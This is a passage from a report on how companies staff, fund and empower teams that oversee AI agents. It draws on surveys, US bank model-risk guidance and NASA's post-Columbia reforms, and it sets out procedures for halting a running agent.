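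The direct evidence is mixed. IBM's reported 25% reduction in incidents does not measure speed. At the company that He and colleagues studied, careful review remained slow, and the overall figures improved only because more code skipped it. In 2019 DORA, a research group at Google, reported from a survey of technology workers that organisations with heavyweight approval processes were 2.6 times as likely to be among the slowest and least reliable performers. It found no evidence that formal approval by people outside the team reduced failures. The survey shows a correlation, and organisations may have added approvals because of past failures. It also predates agents, which produce changes much faster than those teams did.

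These findings make more sense if we separate the number of checks from the capacity to carry them out. Adding a check almost always delays the changes that must pass it. Adding reviewers to an existing check shortens the queue, and better screening or a clear rule for low-risk agents can do the same more cheaply. An oversight team can reasonably promise faster deployment when it asks for more reviewers at a backlogged check. If it asks for a new check, it should acknowledge that launches will probably take longer and justify the delay by the incidents it expects to prevent.

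## Where oversight staff sit and who pays for them

An oversight team that gets approval for more reviewers must still decide which department they will join and whose budget will pay them. A reviewer in a department far removed from the agents' work may not know that work well enough to spot a mistake, and one paid from a temporary project's budget may be gone within a year.

### Central, embedded and mixed teams

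A company can put its oversight staff in one central team, spread specialists across the business units that run agents, or have a small central team set rules for reviewers in those units.

| Question | One central team | Specialists in each unit | Small centre with embedded reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who hires the reviewers? | Head of oversight | Head of the business unit | The unit, with the centre's agreement |
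| Who appraises them? | Head of oversight | Head of the business unit | The unit and the centre together |
| Who sees problems first? | The unit, which then has to tell the team | The unit's own specialist | The embedded reviewer, who tells the unit and the centre |
| What breaks as agents multiply? | Reviewers fall behind or know less about each agent | Standards drift apart, and small groups can't cover absences | The centre loses track of how carefully each unit reviews |

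Mastercard has a central team for AI oversight, formed in 2022 when the payments company merged the AI work of its privacy and data strategy functions into one programme, according to the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*. The report was produced by Credo AI and IAPP, a professional association for people who work in privacy and AI governance. A small core of lawyers, compliance officers, policy experts and data scientists screens AI projects from every department and concentrates on the riskier ones. It calls in other experts, such as intellectual property lawyers, when needed, and a council of senior leaders reviews anything that might be high-risk.

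A central team can apply the same standard everywhere and send its reviewers to whichever unit is busiest. But it depends on other people to report problems. A reviewer in the manufacturer's risk department would probably have heard about the duplicate payments from the clerk who noticed them.

Cohere, which builds AI models for businesses, embeds its specialists across the organisation, so product and safety staff get their feedback directly. Cohere mainly oversees models it builds itself, and a company that only deploys agents may not have people with that technical knowledge in every unit. An embedded specialist often hears about a problem before anyone reports it, but the manager who sets her pay may also want the agent launched.

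Small groups also cope badly with absences. The hypothetical company with 340 agents needed 25 people a day to review high-stakes actions at 80% utilisation. If one is ill, utilisation for the other 24 rises to 83%. If the company splits the 25 evenly among five units, one absence leaves a unit with four reviewers at 100% utilisation, and their queue grows until the fifth comes back. Another unit can lend a reviewer only if both units work in much the same way.

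At IBM, a core team in the privacy office runs the oversight process, and compliance specialists in the business units help manage assessments and controls for new AI systems. At TELUS, a Canadian telecoms company, executives in each area appoint "data stewards", who receive special training and help their colleagues submit impact assessments.

For most companies with hundreds of agents, the best choice is probably a mixed structure, with a central team and reviewers embedded in the units, because it keeps reviewers close to the work they check. The central team needs a say in the embedded reviewers' pay and promotion, and it has to plant the same errors in each unit so that it can compare them. As a company adds agents, it has more reviewers to test, so the central team has to grow too, though more slowly than the units.

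Some companies arrive at an oversight structure by accident. The recruitment company Randstad has no independent AI governance function and runs the work from its joint legal and data protection department, which was the first to notice possible legal problems with AI in 2018. The programme moved further from the IT department after a chief technology officer left. *Head of AI Security Roles Surge in Large Organizations* (Coker, 2026) describes a report by the research firm IANS in which 65% of large organisations had a head of AI security, but accountability for AI governance remained unsettled.

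The case studies are the companies' own accounts, and they describe AI in general rather than large numbers of agents. IAPP concludes that there is no clear best practice for where to put the oversight team.

### An interview study of German public agencies

Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, asked whether government bodies could oversee agents with the structures they already had. Schmitz interviewed officials in six German agencies (three federal, two state and one municipal), all six recruited from a course on AI in the public sector that he coordinated. The interviews followed a common guide with room for follow-up questions and were meant to last about 30 minutes. The researchers then labelled passages in the transcripts and grouped the labels into themes (open coding).

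In these agencies, data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility each had a separate unit or officer, often with the power to veto a project. Project teams went to them when an event required it, such as a new project, a new kind of data or the move from a trial to a prototype. Oversight mostly stopped once a project was approved. Interviewees often called the relationship with compliance staff adversarial, and some said they reduced a project's scope before those staff saw it. Only one interviewee knew of a body in their organisation with formal authority over AI specifically.

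Schmitz and colleagues argue that agents make this arrangement unworkable because they produce events far more often than ordinary software projects do. Each contact between a project team and a separate unit takes time, and the agencies already found those contacts too expensive. Most interviewees agreed that oversight duties have to move to the departments that use the agents. But staff who work with an agent every day may let it influence their judgement of it. The researchers therefore expect that some central oversight will have to remain, and think specialist units could still handle testing before launch and occasional audits.

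The argument about volume applies equally to companies. The 340 agents in the headcount example take 62,000 actions a day, and no separate department could discuss more than a tiny fraction of them with the people who run the agents. Companies can also act on the advice more easily than agencies can, because a chief executive can reorganise departments without being bound by administrative law as an agency is.

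Companies may need stronger central oversight than agencies do, because a sales department that earns money from an agent has more reason to overlook the agent's mistakes than an office that processes building permits does. The study includes no companies, so we can't tell from it how much this matters.

The sample is also very small, with six volunteers from one course. Most people on the course declined to take part, often for information security and privacy reasons, so the agencies with the most sensitive systems may be missing. The interviews covered existing digital projects and what officials expected agents to change, so the conclusions about agents are partly a forecast. The study provides better evidence of how separate compliance units hinder projects than of how well mixed teams of project and compliance staff work. Interviewees who had worked in mixed teams did report more successful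 projects.

### Four ways to pay for oversight

The company with 340 agents needs about 47 employees to cover review every weekday. At $200,000 a year each, they cost $9.4 million, and another $600,000 for software and testing brings the oversight budget to $10 million. Suppose the company spends $100 million a year on AI in total.

The company could pay for oversight from a central budget, charge the units that deploy agents, set aside a fixed 10% of AI spending, or make each project pay for the first year of its agents' oversight. All four methods can raise $10 million in the first year, but that funding would change differently in the two cases the table compares. In the first, the company doubles its agents to 680, which doubles the oversight it needs. In the second, it keeps its 340 agents but freezes new projects and tells every department to spend 20% less.

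| Source of money | Agents double (need: $20 million) | Company cuts costs (need: $10 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Central budget | $10 million until the next budget round | $8 million |
| Charges to units | $20 million, if units register every agent | $10 million, or about $8 million if units get 14 agents moved to a lower tier |
| 10% of AI spending | $14 million, if AI spending rises by 40% | $8 million, if AI spending falls by 20% |
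| Project money | $10 million for one year, then nothing | Nothing |

A central budget is simple to run, and the oversight team doesn't lose income when it rejects an agent. But business units get extra agents reviewed for free, so they have no reason to limit how many they add. After a 20% cut, the remaining $8 million pays for the software and 37 reviewers, while the agents keep running as before.

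Charging the units makes them consider what oversight costs, provided the charge reflects the work. An equal charge would come to about $29,400 per agent. But reviewers spend most of their time on the 40 high-stakes agents, which cost about $152,000 each a year to oversee, while the other 300 cost $13,000 each. With an equal charge, the units running lower-risk agents would pay most of the cost of overseeing the high-stakes ones. If the charge were based on risk tiers, a department could see that an agent that saves it $100,000 a year by paying suppliers isn't worth running, because overseeing it costs more than it saves.

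Tiered charges also give units a strong reason to argue for a lower tier, since each high-stakes agent they get reclassified saves them about $139,000. In a bad year, reclassifying 14 agents would cut the bill by almost $2 million without making them any less dangerous. This is another reason for the oversight team to assign the tiers itself. The IT department should also refuse accounts to agents that are not in the register, because otherwise units can avoid the charge by hiding agents.

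An oversight budget set as a fixed share of AI spending rises with that spending and needs no yearly negotiation, but the price of AI has little to do with its risk. At a 10% share, if a cheaper model cut the company's AI spending to $60 million, the oversight budget would fall to $6 million, although the agents would still make the same payments. When the number of agents doubles, spending may rise much less, because copies of an agent share development costs. In a cost-cutting year, the oversight budget could fall along with AI spending, or it could rise if the company lays off staff to spend more on AI.

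Project money is the easiest to obtain, because a reviewer's wages look small compared with the savings promised from a new agent. It runs out just as the project team moves on. When the company doubles its agents, the 340 new ones come with $10 million in project money, but the money for the old ones has run out. With project money alone, the manufacturer's invoice agent would have had no paid reviewer in its second year.

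Combining a central budget, tiered charges and project money would work better than using any of them alone. Suppose the central budget pays $2 million for the rules, the register and the periodic re-approval of agents, and tiered charges cover the other $8 million. If the number of agents doubles, the shortfall until the next budget round is $2 million, compared with $10 million if the central budget paid for everything. A 20% cut to the central budget removes only $400,000. Project money is useful for one-off work, such as testing an agent before launch.

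### Team sizes, budgets and pay

IAPP's 2025 report gives the most detailed figures on AI governance teams, but its survey dates from spring 2024, when far fewer companies were running agents. More than 670 people in 45 countries responded. 64% said their organisation's AI governance budget was too small for its obligations and objectives, and 18% said it was sufficient. Where the privacy or legal department led the work, about two-thirds had less than $100,000 a year, which would pay the hypothetical reviewer for six months. Some of these budgets may leave out salaries that another department pays. Among respondents with $1 million to $4.9 million, 55% still called the budget insufficient. A majority called it sufficient only among the few with more than $5 million.

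Respondents to the IAPP survey expected to need an average of 9.8 people for AI governance over the following twelve months. A few very large organisations raise that average, and 78% of respondents gave a number between one and ten. Only 10 of 671 needed none. IAPP presents these people as additional employees, but elsewhere in the report it describes them as people the organisation will need "to task" with AI governance, which could include existing staff who spend a few hours a week on it. That might explain why only 8% of organisations were recruiting AI governance professionals.

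A shortage of qualified AI professionals was a problem for 31% of respondents in one of the report's charts, but 23.5% in its summary. The two figures are consistent if the chart covers only the 77% of organisations that were already working on AI governance. Lack of understanding of the technology was a more common problem, at 49%.

More recent evidence on hiring comes from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. 105.5 The Dove's *The AI governance confidence gap* (2026), which relays material from the compliance software vendor Vanta, cites a count of job advertisements in eight EU countries by the firm Axipro. Axipro counted 3,004 advertisements for building AI and 446 for governing it, or about seven to one. Half of the governance jobs were at companies with more than 5,000 employees. Advertisements are a poor measure of staffing, because a company that gives the work to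 its privacy lawyer doesn't advertise for anyone, but they do suggest that a smaller company will have to compete with large ones for experienced people.

IAPP ran a new governance survey in 2026. In *Digital governance in 2026*, LaLonde (2026) told members that the results would help them compare their budgets and resources with those of their peers. IAPP's *Navigate* (2026), which draws on that survey, covers risks rather than team sizes. Nearly 600 participants each chose three risks from a list of 22; 20% chose lack of budget and resources for governance, and 18% chose their own business giving governance a lower priority. These percentages can't show whether the 64% has improved, because someone with an inadequate budget might still have considered three other risks more important.

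Kanthasamy and Jones (2025) surveyed more than 1,600 people in over 60 countries in March and April 2025 for their *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26*. LaLonde's *Privacy Salary Benchmark*, an IAPP pay guide from late 2026, still relies on their data.

| Field of work | Median salary |
|---|---|
| Privacy only | $123,000 |
| AI governance only | $151,800 |
| Privacy and AI governance | $169,700 |
| Technical AI governance in the technology sector | $221,000 |

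Respondents who worked on both privacy and AI governance earned $46,700 more than those who worked only on privacy, but a privacy officer who takes on AI governance may not get a rise that large. People who do both jobs may be more senior or work in countries with higher salaries. At least 77% of respondents held an IAPP certificate, so they may also earn more than others in the field. The comparison still suggests that a company will pay noticeably more for an experienced AI governance specialist than for an additional privacy officer.

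### A warning from privacy teams

Privacy is an older function that often inherits AI work, and many privacy teams are short of money and staff. ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT audit, security and privacy, surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals worldwide. The median privacy team had five people, down from eight a year earlier. Of the respondents, 43% said their budgets were too small, and half expected a cut within twelve months. Technical posts were more often short of staff than legal ones (47% to 37%). Nearly two-thirds said their job was more stressful than five years earlier, and 61% named a shortage of resources as a cause of stress.

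Even with a supportive board, most respondents did not expect a larger privacy budget. According to ISACA's summary of the findings, 56% of respondents thought their board gave privacy enough priority. IDM's *Budget Cuts Hit Privacy Teams Hard* (2026) reports that 29% of that group expected a larger budget, compared with 14% of those whose boards did not give it enough priority.

Survey respondents are not a random sample of companies. ISACA sent its questionnaire in September 2025 to 47,600 people who held one of two of its certificates or had a privacy job title, and about 4% replied. People under strain may have been more willing to reply. The fall from eight to five doesn't prove that a typical team lost three people, because respondents differ from year to year and more of them may have come from small organisations this time. The cuts that respondents expect may never happen. IAPP's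 respondents have similar reasons to want more money for governance, and both associations sell training and certificates to people in the field.

Despite these reservations, the fall in team size is large enough to worry a company that plans to give its privacy team oversight of its agents. The 20 hours a day of periodic re-approval in the example would occupy all five members of the median privacy team, leaving them no time to review payments or answer privacy questions.

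### Adding oversight to an existing job

Many companies have already made this choice. In another survey, IAPP found that 80% of respondents had taken on an extra responsibility alongside their privacy job, and 68% of those, or more than half of all respondents, had taken on AI governance.

Companies have good reasons to give AI oversight to their privacy staff, who already assess new systems, know where the company keeps its sensitive data, and in Europe often have the authority to delay a project. IBM adapted the tool it had built for privacy assessments instead of building a new one. Jones, Kanthasamy and LaLonde (2025) warn in *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025* that separate teams may deal badly with risks that cross several fields. An agent that leaks customer records, for example, creates both a privacy problem and a security problem, and a combined team would not have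 to settle which team is responsible.

IAPP also reports that 67% of respondents were confident of complying with the EU's AI Act when the privacy function led AI governance, against 52% overall and 36% when IT led it. The association takes this as a sign that the privacy function is better suited to leading the work. But many of its respondents work in privacy, and the figures measure confidence rather than actual compliance. Organisations where IT leads were also less likely to be using AI, so some of them may not have started preparing.

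One argument against combining the jobs is time, and another is that each profession looks for different problems. A privacy lawyer asks whether an agent may read a customer's file but has no particular reason to ask how an invoice agent recognises duplicates. Security staff would examine the agent's account and permissions, but the duplicate payments broke no access rule. Someone from finance would have been more likely to ask what happens when a supplier renumbers its bills.

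IAPP says AI governance staff should understand the technology, have worked in risk or compliance, and be able to turn a law into instructions people can follow. Large companies divide these tasks among several people, while small ones look for someone who can do all of them. Overseeing agents also requires people who can read logs and permission settings, and people who can estimate from a sample how many errors reviewers are missing. The profession is still defining its jobs. In the introduction to *AI Governance Skills Framework*, which IAPP published in September 2026, Casovan asks whether every organisation needs an AI governance manager.

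Companies can train people for much of this work. More than half of ISACA's respondents said at least half of their privacy staff started their careers in a completely different field, and 48% said their teams were training interested colleagues from other teams.

Whether an employee can handle the extra duty depends on how much other work the company takes away. A privacy officer who gives one day a week to agents has about 44 days a year for them, or 176 hours at four hours of review a day. At the example's 15 hours per agent, she can periodically re-approve about twelve agents. A company with twelve agents can reasonably add the work to her job, as long as it gives a fifth of her present duties to someone else. A company with 340 agents would need 29 such part-time reviewers for re-approval alone. Six full-time reviewers could do the same work and would be easier to train and manage.

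## What gives an oversight team the power to refuse

If the department that wants an agent can launch it despite a reviewer's objection, the review is only advisory. Six full-time reviewers could then re-approve all 340 agents on schedule and still have no effect on any of them.

Suppose the manufacturer's sales department builds an agent that refunds dealers who report short deliveries, and wants it running before the end of the year. An oversight analyst notices that the agent never checks a dealer's claim against the warehouse's records, and she wants to refuse approval. Her power to refuse has six sources.

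| Source of power | What it means for the analyst | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | She can show how a dealer would exploit the gap | Sales explains the problem away |
| Independence | Nobody in sales sets her pay or needs her approval to meet a target | She looks for reasons to say yes |
| Standing | Senior managers treat her refusal as a decision | They thank her for her input and launch |
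| Access to information | She can read the agent's permissions, tests and logs without asking sales | She reviews what sales chose to show her |
| Protected budget | The sales director can't get her post cut next year | She saves her refusals for the very worst cases |
| Route to the board | She can take a dispute above the executive who wants the launch | That executive settles the dispute |

None of these easily makes up for the lack of another. An analyst who can reach the board but doesn't understand dealers will probably make a mistake in front of the directors, who then won't listen again. Access to information is the easiest to overlook, because a team that sees only a prepared demonstration doesn't know what it is missing.

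A company can check whether its reviewers have any power by listing the launches they delayed, narrowed or stopped in the past year. At a company with 340 agents, an empty list suggests that the reviewers lack power, because it is unlikely that every proposal was sound.

### Effective challenge in American banks

US banks have the longest experience of giving internal reviewers this kind of power. They use models, meaning quantitative methods that turn data into estimates, to score borrowers, value securities and detect fraud. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many banks relied on models that underestimated how much their investments could fall at the same time. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) attributes part of the losses to a lack of independent challenge to those models.

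The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, responded in April 2011 with *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually known as SR 11-7. Its central idea is effective challenge, a critical review that can get a model changed. Under the guidance, effective challenge requires incentives, competence and influence.

The guidance deals with incentives by reserving validation for people who did not build the model, don't use it and have no stake in the verdict. According to Sullivan & Cromwell's law firm memo *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the guidance also suggested tying validators' pay to the quality of their validations and to how critical and unbiased they were. The detailed guidance called for control staff to have formal power to restrict a model's use, which was part of their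 influence.

Typically, a bank's developers first write down the purpose, data and assumptions of a new credit-scoring model. Validators then examine the reasoning, rerun the model on other data and compare its predictions with what borrowers did. They approve the model, approve it with limits or send it back. The bank lists the model in an inventory, along with models in development and those recently retired, and reviews the model at least once a year. Internal audit checks whether this process works, and the board or its delegates approve the policy behind it each year.

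Large banks turned these duties into permanent departments. The consultancy McKinsey estimated in 2017 that the number of models at large institutions was growing by 10% to 25% a year, so validators had plenty of work. Other rules strengthened the validators' position. The OCC's standards for large banks set out a role for each of the three lines (OCC, 2023). The version adopted in 2014 also gave the head of risk unrestricted access to the board, and required the board or its risk committee to approve that person's appointment, removal and pay.

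### How well it worked

These structures exist, but there is little evidence that they prevented losses. Much of what outsiders know comes from investigations of failures, and two of these show how a bank can have the structures and still lack effective challenge.

In January 2012, a JPMorgan trading unit had exceeded its risk limit while building a position in credit derivatives that would eventually lose more than $6 billion. The unit wanted to switch to a new model of how much it could lose on a bad day, which roughly halved the measured risk. The bank's model review group, which was separate from the traders, approved the model at the end of the month. JPMorgan's own investigation later found that the unit had pressed for quick approval and that the model ran on spreadsheets into which someone copied data by hand. One formula divided by a sum instead of an average, which probably made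 the market look half as volatile as it was. The reviewers had noticed the manual process but accepted the unit's promise to automate it, and the unit did not do so.

SR 11-7 was only nine months old at the time, so JPMorgan might have done better later. But the guidance was 11 years old in April 2022, when Silicon Valley Bank's own model showed that rising interest rates would push the bank past a risk limit. The bank changed the model's assumption about how long depositors would leave their money, which lowered the measured risk although the bank still held the same assets. In a review published after the bank collapsed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve found the change poorly supported.

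We can't learn much from these failures about how often validation works, because when validation stops a bad model, there are no losses to investigate. Comparing banks before and after 2011 wouldn't settle the question either, because regulators introduced new capital rules and stress tests in the same years. There is some evidence from a related field that supervisors can get banks to spend money they would otherwise save. In a speech, the head of the OCC (2024) credited years of supervisory pressure over neglected computer systems for part of banks' resilience to the CrowdStrike outage that July. But this is weak evidence, because the OCC was assessing its own work and computer outages are a different problem from bad models.

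### What replaced SR 11-7

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation withdrew SR 11-7, the earlier guidance on model risk management. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026) replaces it and keeps the principle of effective challenge, but drops much of the advice on how banks can achieve it.

| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
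|---|---|---|
| Effective challenge requires | Incentives, competence and influence | Expertise, independence, and the standing and influence to bring about change |
| Validators' independence | Detailed advice, including on pay | Enough to stay objective |
| Review of each model | At least yearly | No set interval |
| Board | Approves policy every year, directly or through delegates | No specific duties |
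| Banks covered | All that the agencies supervised, in proportion to size and model use | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Departing from the guidance | Formally allowed, but tied to "supervisory expectations" | Brings no supervisory criticism in itself |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Out of scope |

A smaller bank may fall under SR 26-2 if it relies heavily on complex models. The agencies can act against a bank of any size if poor management of its models leads to illegal, unsafe or unsound practices.

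The agencies cite fifteen years of supervisory experience, feedback from banks and advances in modelling as reasons for the changes. They want each bank to fit its controls to its own risks. They exclude generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", but expect banks to use their ordinary risk management to decide how to govern these systems. Another opinion article, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (2026), defends the exclusion, arguing that any fixed framework would soon be out of date. It also welcomes the agencies' recognition that failing to use models can be a risk.

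The critical article in American Banker accepts that SR 11-7 was a poor fit for language models and objects only that nothing replaced it. Under the old guidance, a model had an owner and an independent validator whom an examiner could name. With agents, one agent's output becomes another's input, and a bank may have nobody responsible for what the whole chain does. Examiners can still ask how a bank challenges its agents, but the bank now has to work out the answer alone. This worry is fair, because a bank that has to choose its own standard for agents will be tempted to choose one that its agents already meet.

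The agencies promised to ask the public about this. In April, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said a joint request for information on model risk, including banks' use of generative and agentic AI, would come "in the near future". A month later, Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) still described it as a plan. The OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026), which runs to 13 November, doesn't list it. The request does not seem to have come out by then, though the list skips two numbers and an agency could have published it by another route. The FDIC has separately requested comment on its computer examinations, including on how examiners can tell unsafe adoption of new technology from well-controlled experiments, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. That request mentions agentic AI but doesn't cover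 model risk management as a whole.

On 4 November the OCC (2026) published a framework to help its examiners assess generative and agentic AI, which it calls "Super Intelligence", the federal government's new term for AI. One of the framework's sixteen components includes independent challenge. The framework also covers who can approve an agent at each stage of its life, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). This partly answers the critics, since examiners now have a common set of topics. But the framework creates no new expectations for banks, and Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) points out that it mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do.

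### Whether the validation teams will shrink

A bank can shrink its validation team without anyone deciding that validation matters less. Suppose a bank has 900 models, and each needs a 60-hour review every year. If each validator works 1,500 hours a year, the bank needs 36 validators. The new guidance defines a model more narrowly, excluding simple spreadsheet calculations, so the bank removes 150 models from its inventory. It then reviews half of the remaining 750 every year and the other half every three years. The workload falls from 900 reviews a year to 500, and the bank needs 20 validators.

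The bank could assign the other 16 people to review its agents. At 15 hours per agent per year, as in the earlier example, they could re-approve about 1,600 agents a year. Some would need training, because an expert in credit statistics may never have examined an agent's permissions. But if no rule requires the 16 spare posts, a finance director may prefer to cut them and save the money.

Validators have also lost some of the authority they got from examiners. An executive who wouldn't listen to a validator might listen to a warning that the regulator would find the same fault and report it to the board. Under a rule that took effect for the OCC and FDIC on 2 November, examiners need a stronger case before they formally require a bank to fix something. National Law Review's *OCC and FDIC Finalize Standards for Unsafe or Unsound Practices and MRAs* (2026) explains that examiners must generally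 show a violation of law or a reasonable expectation of material financial harm. They can note lesser weaknesses as "supervisory observations", which the bank need not correct or present to its board. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to scrap such limits because of AI-enabled threats.

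Regulators are still interested in agents, however. In October, Khaleej Times carried a Reuters report that all three agencies were asking banks what limits they put on agents, who approves the agents' actions and how the bank could shut them down (*Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, 2026). Banks also have a financial reason to keep validators, since a bad credit model loses money regardless of the guidance.

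No public figures yet show what banks have done with their validation teams since April. Most likely, banks that found validation useful will keep most of it, and banks that did it to satisfy examiners will cut it. Headcount alone won't distinguish the two, because a bank can move validators to work on agents or keep them but give them less power. A better measure would be how many models and agents validators restricted or sent back each year, before and after the change.

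### The technical authority NASA created after Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of foam from the fuel tank had struck its wing just after launch. During the flight, engineers asked for pictures of the damage, but managers did not obtain them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove it was safe.

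The shuttle programme controlled its own schedule, budget and exceptions to technical requirements, and paid for much of the safety work that was supposed to check it. In August 2003 the board recommended an independent technical authority, funded directly by NASA headquarters and with no responsibility for schedule or programme cost. Only this authority would be able to grant exceptions to technical standards, and it would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch.

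The power to define an anomaly matters because if the oversight team can't decide what goes in the incident log, the log will show very few incidents. Foam had hit space shuttles before the Columbia accident, and because those shuttles returned safely, managers came to treat foam strikes as a maintenance problem. A sales department could do the same with its refund agent by recording each wrongful refund as a "dealer data issue".

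NASA first gave the new authority to its chief engineer, who delegated parts of it to specialists through written warrants. From 2006 it moved the role into the engineering organisations of its space centres, closer to the projects. This departs somewhat from the board's design but keeps the funding of these posts separate from the projects. That separation is the part of the design that is hardest for a project to get around, because a manager under schedule pressure still can't cut the pay of an engineer who objects.

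The new arrangements faced a public test in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and chief safety officer both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers redesigned a part of the fuel tank that might shed foam. Administrator Michael Griffin overruled them. The two officials put their objections on record but did not appeal, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle.

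Discovery returned safely, but that doesn't prove Griffin right, since a shuttle with a one-in-ten chance of disaster would also usually return. Unlike in 2003, though, the objection reached NASA's leadership before the launch, and everyone knew who had accepted the risk.

### Veto, escalation and advice

A company can give a reviewer's objection one of three effects. With a veto, the agent does not launch unless a named senior person overrules the reviewer. With a duty to escalate, the reviewer must take the dispute to someone more senior, who decides. With an advisory opinion, the team that wants the launch decides.

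| Effect of an objection | If nobody acts | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | The agent stays off | The launch team has to make its case | Reviewers block too much, or fear using it |
| Duty to escalate | Depends on the rule | A person who can weigh both sides decides | Senior managers become the bottleneck |
| Advisory opinion | The agent launches | Quick, and invites frank discussion | The team ignores it |

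A company's escalation rule has to specify whether the launch waits while an objection is escalated. If the launch doesn't wait, the sales director can be hard to reach until the refund agent is live. The rule should also require the reviewer to escalate serious objections, because escalating is less personal when she can tell the sales director that she has to do it.

Senior managers can settle only a limited number of disputes between an oversight team and the teams it checks. If reviewers object to 5% of the 340 agents in a year, senior managers have 17 disputes to settle, which they can do properly. If clerks object to 1% of the 2,000 high-stakes actions that those agents take each day, there are 20 disputes a day, too many for senior managers to settle properly. For single actions, the only practical choice is to give the clerks a veto. A team that wants a payment released can then resubmit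 it with better evidence.

A veto that only one senior executive can overrule, in writing, works best for a new agent that moves money or does something else that is hard to reverse. An advisory opinion is enough for an agent that drafts meeting notes. For agents between these two, a veto may cause more delay than the risk justifies, and advice may change nothing. Escalation works best for these cases, as long as there are few enough of them.

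### Stopping an agent that is already running

The authority to stop an agent needs a procedure, because people rarely have time to argue about who may do what while the agent is sending out money. The clerk who halted the invoice agent at ten past eight could have been following such a procedure.

| Question | Rule for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Who may halt it? | Any clerk or engineer who works with it, the treasury department, the oversight team and the owner |
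| On what evidence? | One specific observation that suggests harm or action outside its limits |
| For how long? | Until the head of risk decides; after one working day without a decision, the chief executive takes over and the agent stays off |
| Who may overrule the halt? | The head of risk, or the chief executive after that day; the owner may ask for a restart but cannot order one |
| What goes on record? | Who halted it and why, payments in progress, who restarted it and on what grounds |

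The evidence required to halt an agent should depend on what a mistaken halt costs. Suppose a day without the invoice agent costs €2,000 in overtime and late fees. The duplicate payments came to €280,000, and if the company recovered 80% of that, it lost €56,000. A one-day halt is then worth its cost if it has more than a 3.6% chance of preventing such a loss (2,000 ÷ 56,000), so a clerk who is right only one time in twenty still saves the company money on average. If the company required her to prove that something was wrong before she acted, it would repeat the mistake that the Columbia board described.

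If an agent acts outside its approved purpose, that is a good reason to halt it, even if no harm is visible. Mayer Brown notes that the OCC's framework allows examiners to treat such activity as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable. The approved purpose gives the clerk a clearer test than "something seems off". If the invoice agent starts answering suppliers' emails, she can halt it without judging whether the answers are good.

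Some agents are dangerous to stop. If a bank switches off an agent that blocks fraudulent transfers, thieves can get transfers through until something replaces it. The shutdown procedure for such an agent should include a replacement, perhaps stricter fixed limits and a team of people, and the bank should rehearse the change. A partial halt may be enough. On Toyota's assembly lines, a worker who pulls the cord summons a team leader, and the line stops only if they can't solve the problem in time. Similarly, a company could hold an agent's new payments while somebody checks the last ten.

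Formal authority to stop an agent is of no use to staff who don't know how to stop it. The OCC's framework considers whether the people who oversee an agent have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026) also lists procedures for reversing harmful actions and records detailed enough to reconstruct what an agent did. A company can test most of this by asking an employee, without warning, to halt a harmless agent and timing how long it takes. If the employee has to call the IT department for a password, the procedure has a fault.

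The record of halts can also help show whether people are afraid to use their authority. If a hundred people can stop agents and none does so in a year, the agents may have worked properly, or people may be afraid to act because the last person who stopped one was criticized for it. A clerk who halts an agent in good faith should be told that she did her job, even if she turns out to be wrong.

### The costs of independence

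Independent reviewers can become remote, because they see an agent only at the review gate, after its builders have made most of the choices. They can also become obstructive, because a reviewer usually gets blamed when an agent she approved goes wrong but not when she delays a good one, which gives her a reason to refuse too much. Teams then learn to avoid her, like the German officials who told Schmitz and colleagues that they had trimmed projects before compliance staff saw them.

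Advocates of embedded review reply that a reviewer should work with the team from the start. If the analyst had sat in on the design of the refund agent, she could have asked for the warehouse check in the first week, when adding it would have meant changing a few lines, whereas a refusal in December means missing the year-end deadline. She would also know the dealers better and see informal tests that never appear in a formal report.

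A reviewer who has spent three months helping a team may come to see its agent as partly hers. She will not find it easy to tell the team that its work isn't good enough, and if she proposed one of the agent's limits herself, she is badly placed to judge it.

Neither set of bank guidance requires a separate team to do all the validation. SR 11-7 let developers and users do some of it if an independent person critically reviewed their work. Under SR 26-2, the quality of validation depends on its rigour, not on where the validators sit in the organisation. That is true, but rigour is hard to see from outside and tends to fade when a validator's manager also wants the launch. Separation doesn't guarantee rigour either, since JPMorgan's reviewers sat in a separate group and still gave way.

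The most sensible compromise is to embed the reviewer in the team but, as NASA did, have someone outside the team control her pay. Someone who did not help design a high-risk agent should be the one to give final approval. The company can also rotate reviewers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants full-time but normally moves them after at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to the staff they inspect. Agents change much faster than reactors, so two or three years may be long enough for their reviewers. To discourage needless refusals, the company should judge reviewers on the good agents they delayed as well as the bad ones they approved.

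### Who controls the agent's design

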